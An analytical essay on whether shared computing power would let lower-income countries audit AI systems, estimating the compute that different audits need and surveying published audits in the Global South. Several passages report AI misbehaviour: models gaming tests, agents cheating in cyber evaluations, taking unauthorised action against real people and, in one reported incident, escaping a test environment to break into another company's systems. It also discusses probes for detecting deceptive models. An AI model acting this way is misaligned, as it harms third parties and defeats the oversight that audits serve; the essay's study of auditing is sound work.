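# Shared access to computing power and the ability of developing countries to audit and govern AI

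## Computing power, who has it, and the case for sharing it

Most countries use AI systems that a few foreign companies build, host and update. A government that wants to check how such a system treats its citizens, or to enforce a rule against it, usually has to go through the company that runs it. One proposed remedy is to give lower-income countries shared or subsidised access to computing power, so that their regulators, universities and public auditors can test AI systems on machines those companies don't control. The proposals range from free use of commercial machines to regional centres that several states would own jointly. Judging them requires some understanding of what computing power is, what a government can do with it, and who has it now.

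### What compute is

Compute is the field's term for the computing power used to train, run or test an AI model. A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Each answer takes billions of multiplications and additions, or more. Accelerators, which are chips specialised for this arithmetic, do it faster than ordinary processors. Most accelerators descend from chips for video graphics, so people often call them GPUs (graphics processing units).

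The usual unit for measuring computing use is the accelerator-hour, one chip working for one hour. Chips differ a lot in speed, so analysts also convert them into "H100-equivalents", named after a chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, bases the conversion on each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic, and warns that performance on real jobs can differ.

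Training produces a language model's weights, which begin as random numbers. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, computes a prediction of the next token (a word or a fragment of one), measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this for trillions of tokens. Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the model responds to an input one token at a time. For the simplest designs, engineers estimate about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token at inference and about six in training, so training takes about three times as much computation per token. It needs far more computation in total because it processes so many tokens. Training a leading model occupies many thousands of linked accelerators for weeks or months, while a mid-sized finished model runs on a single machine with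 a handful of them. Fine-tuning, a short bout of further training that adapts an existing model (to a local language, for example), requires an amount of computing between the two.

An audit is a structured, independent examination of a specific AI system that produces documented findings. It consists largely of inference, or running a model. Putting ten thousand questions in Swahili to a chatbot and grading the answers, for example, takes far less computing power than building the chatbot's model.

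### Three ways for a government to use a model

The easiest option is an API (application programming interface), which lets a ministry's software send inputs to a model on a company's machines and get outputs back. The government needs almost no compute of its own. But the weights never leave the company, so an auditor can examine only the model's outputs, not its internals. The company can also read the auditor's questions as they arrive, change the model between tests, raise the price, or close the account.

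A government can instead rent accelerators by the hour from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing in its own data centres over a network, and load its own software on them. It also needs a model whose weights it may download, which in practice means an open-weight model, one that anyone may download and run. With the weights, an auditor can keep a version fixed, repeat the same test a year later and study the activity inside the model as it answers, without depending on the model's maker. The government still depends on the cloud provider, which can end the contract or change its prices and must obey the courts and export rules of its home country.

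The government can also run the model on machines it controls. Control here means the practical power to start, stop, update and inspect the system, whoever owns the building or the chips. A state could own a data centre but lack this power if a foreign contractor held the administrator accounts, and it could have this power over chips it leases. In either case, somebody has to pay for electricity, cooling, repairs and engineers, and the chips almost certainly came from abroad.

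Having more hardware does not give a state more access to a closed model. If a company keeps its weights to itself, a state with ten thousand accelerators can use the model only through the same API as a state with none, unless the company agrees to give more access or a law requires it to.

### Who has it

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts, in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, its members serve in a personal capacity, do not cover military uses, and cannot set rules or prescribe policy. Their first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), appeared in July 2026. It shows where in the world the 500 largest known AI clusters (groups of accelerators wired together to work on one job) are located and where the year's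 notable models came from. The United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive assessment in 2027. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives newer figures based on customs records of where AI chips ended up.

| Measure | United States | China | Everywhere else | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the 500 largest known clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 10% | United Nations Panel |
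| Notable AI models, 2025 | 59 | 35 | 13 | United Nations Panel |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18%, by subtraction | Epoch AI |

The first and last rows do not show a trend, because the cluster shares describe large machines as of May 2025, by Epoch AI's dating, while the chip shares cover all buyers' chips over several years. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) also caution that the Chinese entries in Epoch's cluster data are lower bounds, because so much of China's infrastructure is opaque. A Taiwanese news report on the customs data is a better guide to the trend. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何映辰, 2026) puts the American share of compute acquired in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also reports that China has 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, since it relies more on weaker chips, so chip counts can overstate a country's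 position.

"Everywhere else" covers more than 190 countries, and the lower-income ones hold only part of the computing power in that column. The column also includes Germany, Japan and France, which once led in scientific supercomputing but which Epoch AI describes as marginal among AI clusters. Most countries, including rich ones, are short of AI compute, but poor countries would find it much harder to buy what they lack.

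Counting capacity by location also overstates what governments hold, because companies own most of it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Public machines have fallen behind. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* reports that El Capitan, the largest known public AI supercomputer in May 2025, had less than a quarter of the performance of the largest company cluster, xAI's Colossus. Private firms also made 91% of the notable models of 2025, and the United Nations Panel concludes that many decisions about safeguards, training data and release therefore happen inside those firms.

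The Panel lists steps further up the supply chain at which one supplier has 80% or more of the world market: ASML of the Netherlands for the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan for making leading-edge chips, and Nvidia for designing AI chips. In cloud services, and in selling access to models through APIs, the three largest firms have more than 60% of the market. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

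The Panel concludes from this concentration that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt" to local conditions. Advocates of shared compute can fairly cite this conclusion, but it only partly supports their case. The Panel does not give a number for "most". It attributes the problem to the concentration of compute, evaluation expertise and data where AI companies are located, and does not estimate how much each contributes to the inability to audit. Elsewhere, the assessment says that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up, so it could also be cited to argue that staff are the real constraint.

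### The argument in six premises

The Panel does make a case for pooling. It argues that wider access to compute would reduce dependence and weaken the hold of a supplier who could threaten to withdraw it, and that coalitions of countries may have to combine their data, capital, compute, energy and talent, perhaps with help from the Global Fund for AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed. Its argument for coalitions, however, concerns *developing* AI, an enormous effort that few states could manage alone. Auditing AI is a different job. To get from the Panel's findings to the conclusion that shared compute would let lower-income states oversee AI without depending on the companies they oversee, one needs something like the following:

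1. Auditing AI systems needs compute.
2. Compute that a state rents from foreign firms leaves the state exposed to those firms.
3. Holding compute helps a state to govern AI.
4. States can obtain compute jointly without merely changing whom they depend on.
5. They can afford it.
6. They would use it for oversight.

Whether an audit needs compute is close to an engineering question, and one can calculate the answer for a given audit in accelerator-hours. It is much harder to settle whether holding compute helps a state to govern, which is a causal claim about governments. It helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence against each claim.

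Premise 1 matters if it means that a lack of compute prevents audits that would otherwise happen. It is trivially true if it means only that an audit needs some computer. Evidence against the stronger claim would include cases in which auditors reached serious findings with a laptop and an API account, or had more than enough computing power but failed because they lacked access, legal powers or people. The United Nations Panel gives some reason to look for the second kind of case. It reports that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share, and that outsiders can check certain methods for reading a closed model's internal activity only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access. It also holds that evaluations should cover the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. Part of that work is fieldwork, which accelerators do not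 help with.

Most developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, do not own the chips they train and run them on, as the notes to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* point out. Renting, the subject of premise 2, is therefore not in itself a sign of weakness. A state is dependent in the sense that matters here if a supplier could withdraw, change, price or observe a service *which the state cannot quickly replace*. If a regulator could move its open-weight model and its test data to another cloud provider within a week, the exposure would be slight. A record of suppliers keeping their contracts through political quarrels would weaken the premise too. However, a provider could observe an auditor's questions without leaving a trace and prepare its model for them, and switching providers afterwards would not undo that.

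Premise 3 could be true in at least two ways, which need separate evidence. A regulator with machines could run its own tests instead of relying on the developer's. Or the machines might give the state leverage, because companies want something it has. The Panel takes roughly this second view when it writes that compute within a country's borders is increasingly necessary for autonomy, leverage and national security. Regulators that have compute but still take developers' word would count against the testing version, and states that host a great deal of capacity but have no say over it would count against the leverage version. States that have few machines but still enforce their rules on AI companies would count against both. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) compared 47 countries and territories and separated the activities of a country's own firms from the activities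 on its soil. Vietnam's firms hold one recorded position in the AI supply chain while its territory hosts four; for Switzerland the figures are nine and one. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link establishes government control on its own. An instructive case will be the largest project on Epoch AI's list of planned clusters, a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 is to build and to operate with several American firms.

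Premise 4 requires only that dependence on a regional GPU pool, a stock of accelerators that several countries fund or use under common rules, be milder than the dependence it replaces. It does not require independence, which hardly any country has, so it can hold even though the pool would still buy from Nvidia and Nvidia's leading chips would still come from TSMC. The new dependence could plausibly be milder because installed chips keep working after the seller stops selling, whereas a cloud company can close an account the same afternoon. Evidence that whoever hosts, runs or finances the pool can cut off a member, watch its work or change its terms about as easily as a cloud company can would weaken the premise. A small state might gain little, for example, by swapping a contract with an American firm for a place in the queue at a larger neighbour's data centre.

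AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Any purchase also quickly becomes small relative to the market. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a purchase equal to 1% of this quarter's sales would equal only 0.4% of sales in the same quarter next year. This matters to an auditor only to the extent that the models under test also grow, but some will. Premise 5 fails if the full cost per hour of actual use is well above the rental price and no gain in independence justifies the difference. It also fails if states can afford the machines only by going without the staff and lawyers who would use the results.

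Premises 1 and 5 are in tension. If audits need very little compute, a state can probably buy or rent it alone and has no use for a pool. If they need a great deal, the case for pooling is strong, but the compute may be unaffordable even when countries share the cost. The argument is strongest if audits need more compute than one poor country can afford but no more than ten can afford together. Whether real audits fall in that range is an empirical question.

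That leaves premise 6, which is easy to overlook because it sounds like a matter of good intentions. Accelerators that test a chatbot for bias can also train a start-up's product or run a ministry's translation service. They could also be used for population-scale surveillance, which the Panel worries about from governments as well as businesses. High utilisation would therefore be weak evidence for the premise, because utilisation measures the share of available accelerator-hours that goes to real work, and a centre could be busy day and night without hosting a single audit. Records of who received time on existing public machines, and for what, would be better evidence. If audits took up a negligible share of that time, or if regulators had the right to apply and never did, the premise would be in doubt even if the other five held.

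## How much computing an audit needs

The computing an audit needs can vary by a factor of more than a million, depending on what the auditor wants to find out and how much access the auditor has to the system. A laptop can compare a benefits agency's refusals by region and sex. Training a large language model twice, with and without some suspect data, would take thousands of accelerators several months. Premise 1, that a lack of compute prevents audits that would otherwise happen, may be true of only some of this work.

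### Who audits, and what they can see

In a first-party audit, a developer tests its own model. In a second-party audit, someone with a stake in the system, such as its buyer or funder, commissions the examination, as when a health ministry pays a laboratory to test a triage chatbot before signing the contract. In a third-party audit, an outsider with no stake examines the system, for example a university that neither built nor bought it. One government can be both buyer and regulator, and a ministry that has already announced a new chatbot has some reason to want it to pass.

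An audit also needs criteria to measure a system against, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) includes this requirement in its definition of an audit. The choice of criterion largely determines how much computing the audit needs. An auditor can calculate how many test questions it takes to establish that a chatbot gives wrong dosage advice twice as often in Hausa as in English, but not how many it takes to establish that the chatbot is "fair".

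*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, classifies investigators by the material they can obtain rather than by role, because the same organisation may hold different material in different incidents. A model's owner has its weights and training data. An organisation that deploys another firm's model typically has logs, prompts and traces of the software's actions, but no weights. A regulator who arrives afterwards usually has only inputs and outputs, and needs the company's cooperation to get more. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes much the same distribution of access, and adds that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that controlled tests do not bring out.

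### Records and outcomes

A deployed system produces records of decisions, complaints and corrections. An auditor who has a table of a million benefit decisions can use an ordinary laptop to compare refusals and later reversals between groups in seconds. The main calculation in the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software is equally quick, because it only divides the rate at which the tool selects members of one group by the rate for the group it selects most often.

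Records are the best evidence of what happened to actual people, including the effects of clerks following the software's advice for some applicants and ignoring it for others. However, they leave out anyone who never applied, and they cannot show what the system would have done with a different input. If a system refused rural applicants more often, the refusals alone may not show whether the model used the address or something correlated with it, such as irregular income.

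A supplier that keeps no logs or a ministry that refuses to hand them over could prevent this kind of audit, but a lack of accelerators is very unlikely to. The deploying agency usually holds better records than the regulator, so a legal power to demand them would help the regulator more than extra hardware would.

### Output-only access and a worked example

With output-only, or black-box, access, an auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. The auditor can send two applications that differ only in the address, which removes one weakness of records, and can test the system before it harms anyone. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that an informative audit needs at least this much access. They point out that it provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works whatever the system's internal design, and carries less risk for the company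 than deeper access. AI systems also suit it unusually well, since they are easy to query repeatedly.

An audit of a chatbot might use 5,000 test items in each of four languages and repeat each one ten times because the answers vary, which makes 200,000 answers. If each question and answer together take 1,000 tokens, the audit uses 200 million tokens and costs $2,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. If the auditor instead runs the model on one server that produces 2,000 tokens a second, the audit takes about 28 hours.

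Real prices depend on the mix of tokens, because OpenAI charges separate rates for input, cached input (recently processed text that its machines can reuse) and output. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives the prices of the company's flagship, Astra, and its mid-priced model, Sol. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price of the cheapest model, Luna. The table assumes that each question takes 200 tokens and each answer 800. Its last column adds 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, because many current models write out intermediate steps before they reply and providers bill those steps as output.

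| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the audit | Cost with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $6,720 | $46,720 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $1,680 | $11,680 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $84 | $584 |

The auditor cannot choose the cheap model in the table, because the audit has to test whichever model the public service uses. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* does list a half-price option for customers who can wait up to 24 hours for their answers, which an auditor usually can. However, many models split text in African and South Asian languages into more tokens than English text. If two of the four languages took twice as many tokens as assumed, the bill would rise by half.

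A smaller sample saves far more. Suppose about 10% of the answers are harmful in each of two languages, and the auditor asks the chatbot *n* different questions once in each language. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the languages is then about 1.96 × √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / *n*). This is 1.2 percentage points for 5,000 questions and 3.7 for 500. Asking each question ten times shows how unstable the answers are, but it cannot make up for a narrow choice of questions. An auditor who only wants to know whether there is a ten-point gap could ask 500 questions once in each of four languages, which takes 2 million tokens and costs about $67 on Astra without the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has released a free tool for making such savings. AISI says the tool continues a test where uncertainty is high and stops it where the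 estimate is precise enough.

A second model can do most of the grading, but people have to check its grades, especially in languages it handles badly. At two minutes per answer, checking 1,000 answers in each of four languages would take about 133 hours, and the checkers must know both the language and the subject. For the $67 version of the audit, even a much lighter check would cost more than running the model.

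An auditor who can download the weights may prefer to use a local server. At an assumed 2,000 tokens a second, a server with eight accelerators would finish the job in 28 hours, but real speeds vary several-fold with the model, the chips and the number of questions the server handles at once. At 500 tokens a second, the job would take four and a half days. As a rough check, a model needs about two operations per weight per token, so one with 70 billion weights needs about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for 200 million tokens. A single Nvidia H100 running at a tenth of its rated 8-bit speed would finish these in 39 hours. Even at the slower per-chip speed assumed above, the audit uses about 220 accelerator-hours, and the server could repeat it some 300 times a year. A regional pool of hundreds of chips would therefore be far more than one regulator needs for question-and-answer tests of this size.

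### Long agent tasks

The calculation changes when the system under test is an agent, a model that takes many steps towards a goal with tools such as a web browser or a command line. At each step, the software typically sends the whole record of the task back to the model. If the record grows by 2,000 tokens a step, it is 600,000 tokens long after 300 steps, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 300), or about 90 million tokens. Most of these are repeated, so the price of cached input greatly affects the total. The 90 million tokens would cost over $700 at Astra's full input price of $8 per million, but about $36 at its cached price of $0.40.

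AISI tested models' hacking ability on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and mostly made ten attempts per model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* puts the cost of a 100-million-token test at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The latter two are open-weight models. Ten attempts would thus cost between about $12 and $850, depending on the model.

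*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 1, 2026) covers the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run cost about $50. If every run had cost the median, the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 in total and the 11 completed runs of GPT-6 Astra about $4,700. These sums cover only the use of the models. Designing, building and securing the network took five months, with help from a security firm and a design review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and the wages must have been many times higher.

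Agent tests still provide the best technical argument for premise 1, because a test that allows too little computing can give a wrong answer. AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An auditor who stops each attempt at a million tokens may conclude that a model cannot do something it would have done at 50 million. This mistake is dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is. But a whole series of tests costs thousands of dollars, which an official with an API account could pay with a purchasing card, without owning a chip.

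An audit's other requirements are harder to buy than computing power. AISI reports cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so auditors have to examine the transcripts and cannot rely on the score. The institute also disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test. A regulator that wants to run such tests needs engineers who can build a closed environment and notice when an agent gets out of it.

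### What internal access takes

Internal access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes an input. Casper and colleagues set out which audit techniques depend on this access. Auditors need only queries to use test questions and handwritten attacks, but they cannot read activations or use gradients to search for failures through an ordinary API. A gradient shows how to change an input to make a chosen output more likely, so an auditor who has it can move towards a failure step by step instead of guessing. For this reason Casper and colleagues describe attacks with internal access as more efficient, and to that extent access can replace computing power.

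Fitting the model into memory is often a bigger obstacle than running it for long enough. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights occupies 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits, needs at least thirteen, more than the eight that a typical server holds. An auditor with too little memory can run the model only at impractical speeds, if at all. Sharing makes sense when several countries each need a large machine for a few days a year and none of them could justify buying one. Renting one for those days would also work, unless the auditor had reason to keep the work off a commercial provider's computers.

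Auditors can also run out of disk space. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers of 8,192 numbers each, so it produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token. Saving all the activations for the worked example's 200 million tokens would take about 260 terabytes, so auditors save only a few layers, or averages.

Once the activations are saved, analysing them takes little computing. A common method is to train a probe, a small neural network that predicts some property of a reply, such as whether it is a lie, from the model's outputs or activations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a lie-detection experiment in which the probes had between about 1,200 and 30,000 parameters, while the models examined had 24 to 72 billion. The experiment used at most 3,000 transcripts per model to train a probe. If each transcript were 500 tokens long,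 running them all through the model once would take less than 1% of the computing in the worked example.

### The dispute over output-only access

Casper and colleagues argued in early 2024 that auditors need more than a model's outputs to audit it rigorously. They observed that, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading systems had received little else. A model accepts so many possible inputs, they argue, that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures, such as those that appear only in response to a particular phrase. An auditor who sees only outputs also cannot tell which part of a product produced them. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because of its training or because a separate filter caught a keyword, and a refusal that depends on the filter will stop if the company switches the filter off. A developer who knows the test questions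 can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to documentation, source code, training data and the results of the company's own tests. Auditors can review most of this by reading it, which requires few or no accelerators. Companies have resisted giving such access. Lobbying on the European Union's AI law in 2021, Google maintained that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

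Cen and Alur's position is compatible with this one, though it sounds like the opposite, because the minimum for an informative audit may well be too little for a rigorous one. The two groups disagree mainly about which questions justify deeper access. Casper and colleagues would also reject Cen and Alur's claim that the results of output-only audits are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is true only if the company serves the auditor the same system, in the same way, as it serves everybody else.

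Goyal, Cen and colleagues later tested whether an auditor can detect a developer that answers dishonestly. They trained 1,500 small classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of two classes, and simulated a developer that sometimes swapped responses. When asked for the model's response to one input, it returned the response to another, chosen to give a different but plausible answer. The researchers measured how well probes detected the swaps using AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 however much data or computing they had, because the auditor would already have to know the model's real answer to recognise a swapped one. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden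 layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer a further 0.05.

This is the clearest case so far of an audit that no amount of hardware could fix. But the models were tiny, with five input features and yes-or-no outputs, and a chatbot's paragraph carries far more information. An auditor might catch a substituted chatbot by its style, or by comparing its answers with those that ordinary users receive. However, an output-only test can mislead even when the developer is honest. The United Nations Panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results in them.

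The results were different for fairness, which Goyal and colleagues measured as the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. They used probes to estimate this gap from between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, and larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so they already contain the information the auditor wants.

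In this study, "compute" means the number of parameters in the auditor's probe. The largest probe had about 200,000, which a laptop can train, so advocates of shared compute cannot cite the study as proof that fairness audits need computing power. The study does not measure the computing needed to run the audited model, which makes up most of the total when that model is large.

Evidence suggests that access to a model's internals helps auditors detect lies. Goyal and colleagues trained probes on replies from four open-weight language models that were sometimes instructed to answer falsely. Probes that could read the hidden layer nearest the output scored 0.13 higher on average than probes with no access to hidden layers, and adding deeper layers improved scores by almost nothing. Probes trained on 100 transcripts with that one layer reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for probes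 trained on 3,000 transcripts without it. But when the researchers tested the probes on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind of lie, scores on two of the models were close to guessing. An auditor with full access to a model could therefore still certify it as honest using a detector that misses kinds of lies it was not trained on.

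Other work supports the same conclusion but does not settle the question. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only API access did not. They also cite a comparison by Avi Parrack and colleagues in which deception probes with internal access did only slightly better than methods without it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that evaluators may need internal access for high-stakes questions, and increasingly so as output-only tests reach their limits.

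A regulator in a lower-income country can tell from a chatbot's outputs whether it works in the country's languages and gives men and women the same advice, provided that the company cannot pick out the auditor's queries. But access to outputs alone will often be too weak to establish whether the chatbot conceals something.

### Fine-tuning and retraining

Some questions require an auditor to change the model. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed, and it shows whether a safeguard on an open-weight model would survive retraining by a user. AISI studied open protein models whose developers had filtered the training data to keep hazardous abilities out. It found that the filtering was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning. Testing the models only as released would not have revealed this weakness.

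Fine-tuning takes few accelerator-hours because the amount of text is small, but memory is again the difficulty. Ordinary training software stores the weights, the gradients and a running record for each weight. Together these take about 16 bytes per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs more than a terabyte of memory. Methods that freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones need much less.

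Retraining a model from scratch can show whether particular training data caused a problem. If an auditor suspects that a body of text taught a model to disparage an ethnic group, the direct test is to train one model with the text and one without it, and compare them. The table below compares the computing needed for this and the other tasks. The figures for running models assume the server from the worked example, which has eight accelerators and processes 2,000 tokens a second. The figures for training assume six operations per weight per token and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per accelerator, about 40% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed.

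| Task | Tokens | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items in four languages, once each | 2 million | 2 |
| Running 3,000 transcripts for a lie-detection probe | 1.5 million | 2 |
| Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights | 10 million | 3 |
| The worked example | 200 million | 220 |
| Ten long agent attempts, ignoring savings from caching | 1 billion | 1,100 |
| Training a model with 1 billion weights twice | 2 × 20 billion | 170 |
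| Training a model with 7 billion weights twice | 2 × 2 trillion | 117,000 |
| Training a model with 70 billion weights twice | 2 × 15 trillion | 8.8 million |

Pooling would be decisive for jobs like the experiment with 7 billion weights. A single eight-chip server would take about 20 months to run it, but a shared facility with 200 accelerators could finish it in 24 days. The same facility would need five years for the model with 70 billion weights. One server can train a pair of models with a billion weights in a day, though the results may not hold for larger models. A regulator would probably not run the 7-billion-weight experiment often. It is research that a university might do on a regulator's behalf, and it requires the training data, which developers rarely publish.

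### When the company keeps the weights

A state cannot run most of the tests in this table on closed models, whatever hardware it owns. Only the question-and-answer tests and the agent tests work through the API, where the provider does the computing and includes it in the price. Brundage and colleagues describe internal access to frontier systems as "highly limited" at present, and say that any outside access depends on the developer's discretion.

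A state may have little use for its own computing cluster in an audit, even when the company cooperates. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. If the weights stay on the company's machines, the analysis has to run there too.

An auditor's relationship with the developer can affect which tests it can run. Constantin reports that in November AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards off. A regulator with an ordinary account could not have repeated the test, even with a larger computing budget, because the safeguards would have been on.

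A state can use its own hardware to audit open-weight models, which are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. It cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed ones. If a ministry builds its services on an open-weight model, an auditor with one or two servers can examine almost everything about it except the training data. But an auditor would learn little about a closed chatbot that citizens use by studying an open model of similar ability, however thoroughly.

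Audits can face limits that more accelerators would not remove, as was clear in August 2026 after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The only outside investigation was by the American evaluation group METR, which had three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigation was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and that the investigators could not query the main model involved.

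## What has limited audits in lower-income countries

Few published audits cover AI systems in lower-income countries, and those few used very little computing power. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) is the fullest survey of them. The Eticas Foundation, the nonprofit arm of a company that audits algorithms for public and private clients, published it in July. The survey covers second- and third-party audits over the past decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. One can test premise 1 by checking whether the auditors in these cases lacked computing power or something else.

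### How few there are

Galdon Clavell and Magaard define an audit much as above, but add that the system must be in use or nearly so, and that the auditors must examine its training data, behaviour or effects. They exclude journalism, advocacy, policy mapping and surveys that rate a whole country's readiness for AI. They found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years, and roughly ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia, the Caribbean or South Asia outside India. By comparison, an inventory they cite lists 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, and its compilers often could not find out whether a system was still running.

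The survey's total is approximate. It describes eight cases as audits. Five are from Latin America, two of them unreleased, and three are academic tests of commercial face and speech recognition services in India. The rest of the total presumably comes from work that only arguably counts as an audit, such as LibTech India's analysis of delays in tens of millions of wage payments. The survey also seems to omit audits of internet platforms. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) compares YouTube searches for COVID-19 misinformation in the United States and South Africa, which seems to contradict the finding of no audits in Sub-Saharan Africa. Adding a few platform studies would raise the total, but would not much change the number of audits of systems that governments use to allocate benefits or direct the police.

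### Audits that a funder paid for

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that scores 3.9 million children in a South American country to help local childhood offices prioritize cases. An international institution that had financed the system prompted the audit, and the auditors got broad access to the data under a confidentiality agreement. The model combined 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records and criminal records.

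Officials described the model's output as a child's risk of having their rights violated, but the model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families. The developers had chosen the one of five candidate measures that the model could predict best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, so the model directed caseworkers towards children who resembled the agency's past cases.

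The model had an AUROC of 0.94, so it was very good at ranking separated children above the others. At the threshold that triggers an alert, it caught 73% of the separated children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that the rarity of separation, about 3 children in 1,000, inflates the AUROC. An AUROC does not depend on how common an event is, but rarity does produce many false alarms. The system suggests alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores. If the same rates held for all 3.9 million children, it would flag 195,000, of whom about 8,500 would be separated, and miss another 3,200 separated children.

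The audit also found that the model gave indigenous children higher risk scores than other children, although its developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status. It scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data included no one of that age.

This work needed no special hardware. A table of 3.9 million children and 280 variables holds about 1.1 billion numbers. At eight bytes each, they take up about 9 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good laptop. The auditors compared groups in only the test portion of the data, using Aequitas, an open-source toolkit. They had money, staff and data, but did not control publication. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone acted on the recommendations. The country is still unnamed in the 2026 account. Eticas also audited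 a system that matched job seekers to vacancies and had more than 25,000 people in its database, and that audit remains unreleased too.

The Inter-American Development Bank published the audit it commissioned of Robot Laura, a system that warns hospital staff in Brazil when a patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. Its developer gave the auditors 2,874 records from one hospital in the south of the country. The model predicted deaths about twice as often as they occurred (26.2% against 12.3% for women, and 31.2% against 17.4% for men), a deliberate choice to avoid missing cases. Among patients aged 18 to 39, however, its alerts were correct for 67.9% of the men it flagged but only 39.3% of the women. It also missed at-risk women of that age disproportionately often. The auditors recommended warning hospital staff about these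 disparities and adjusting the model.

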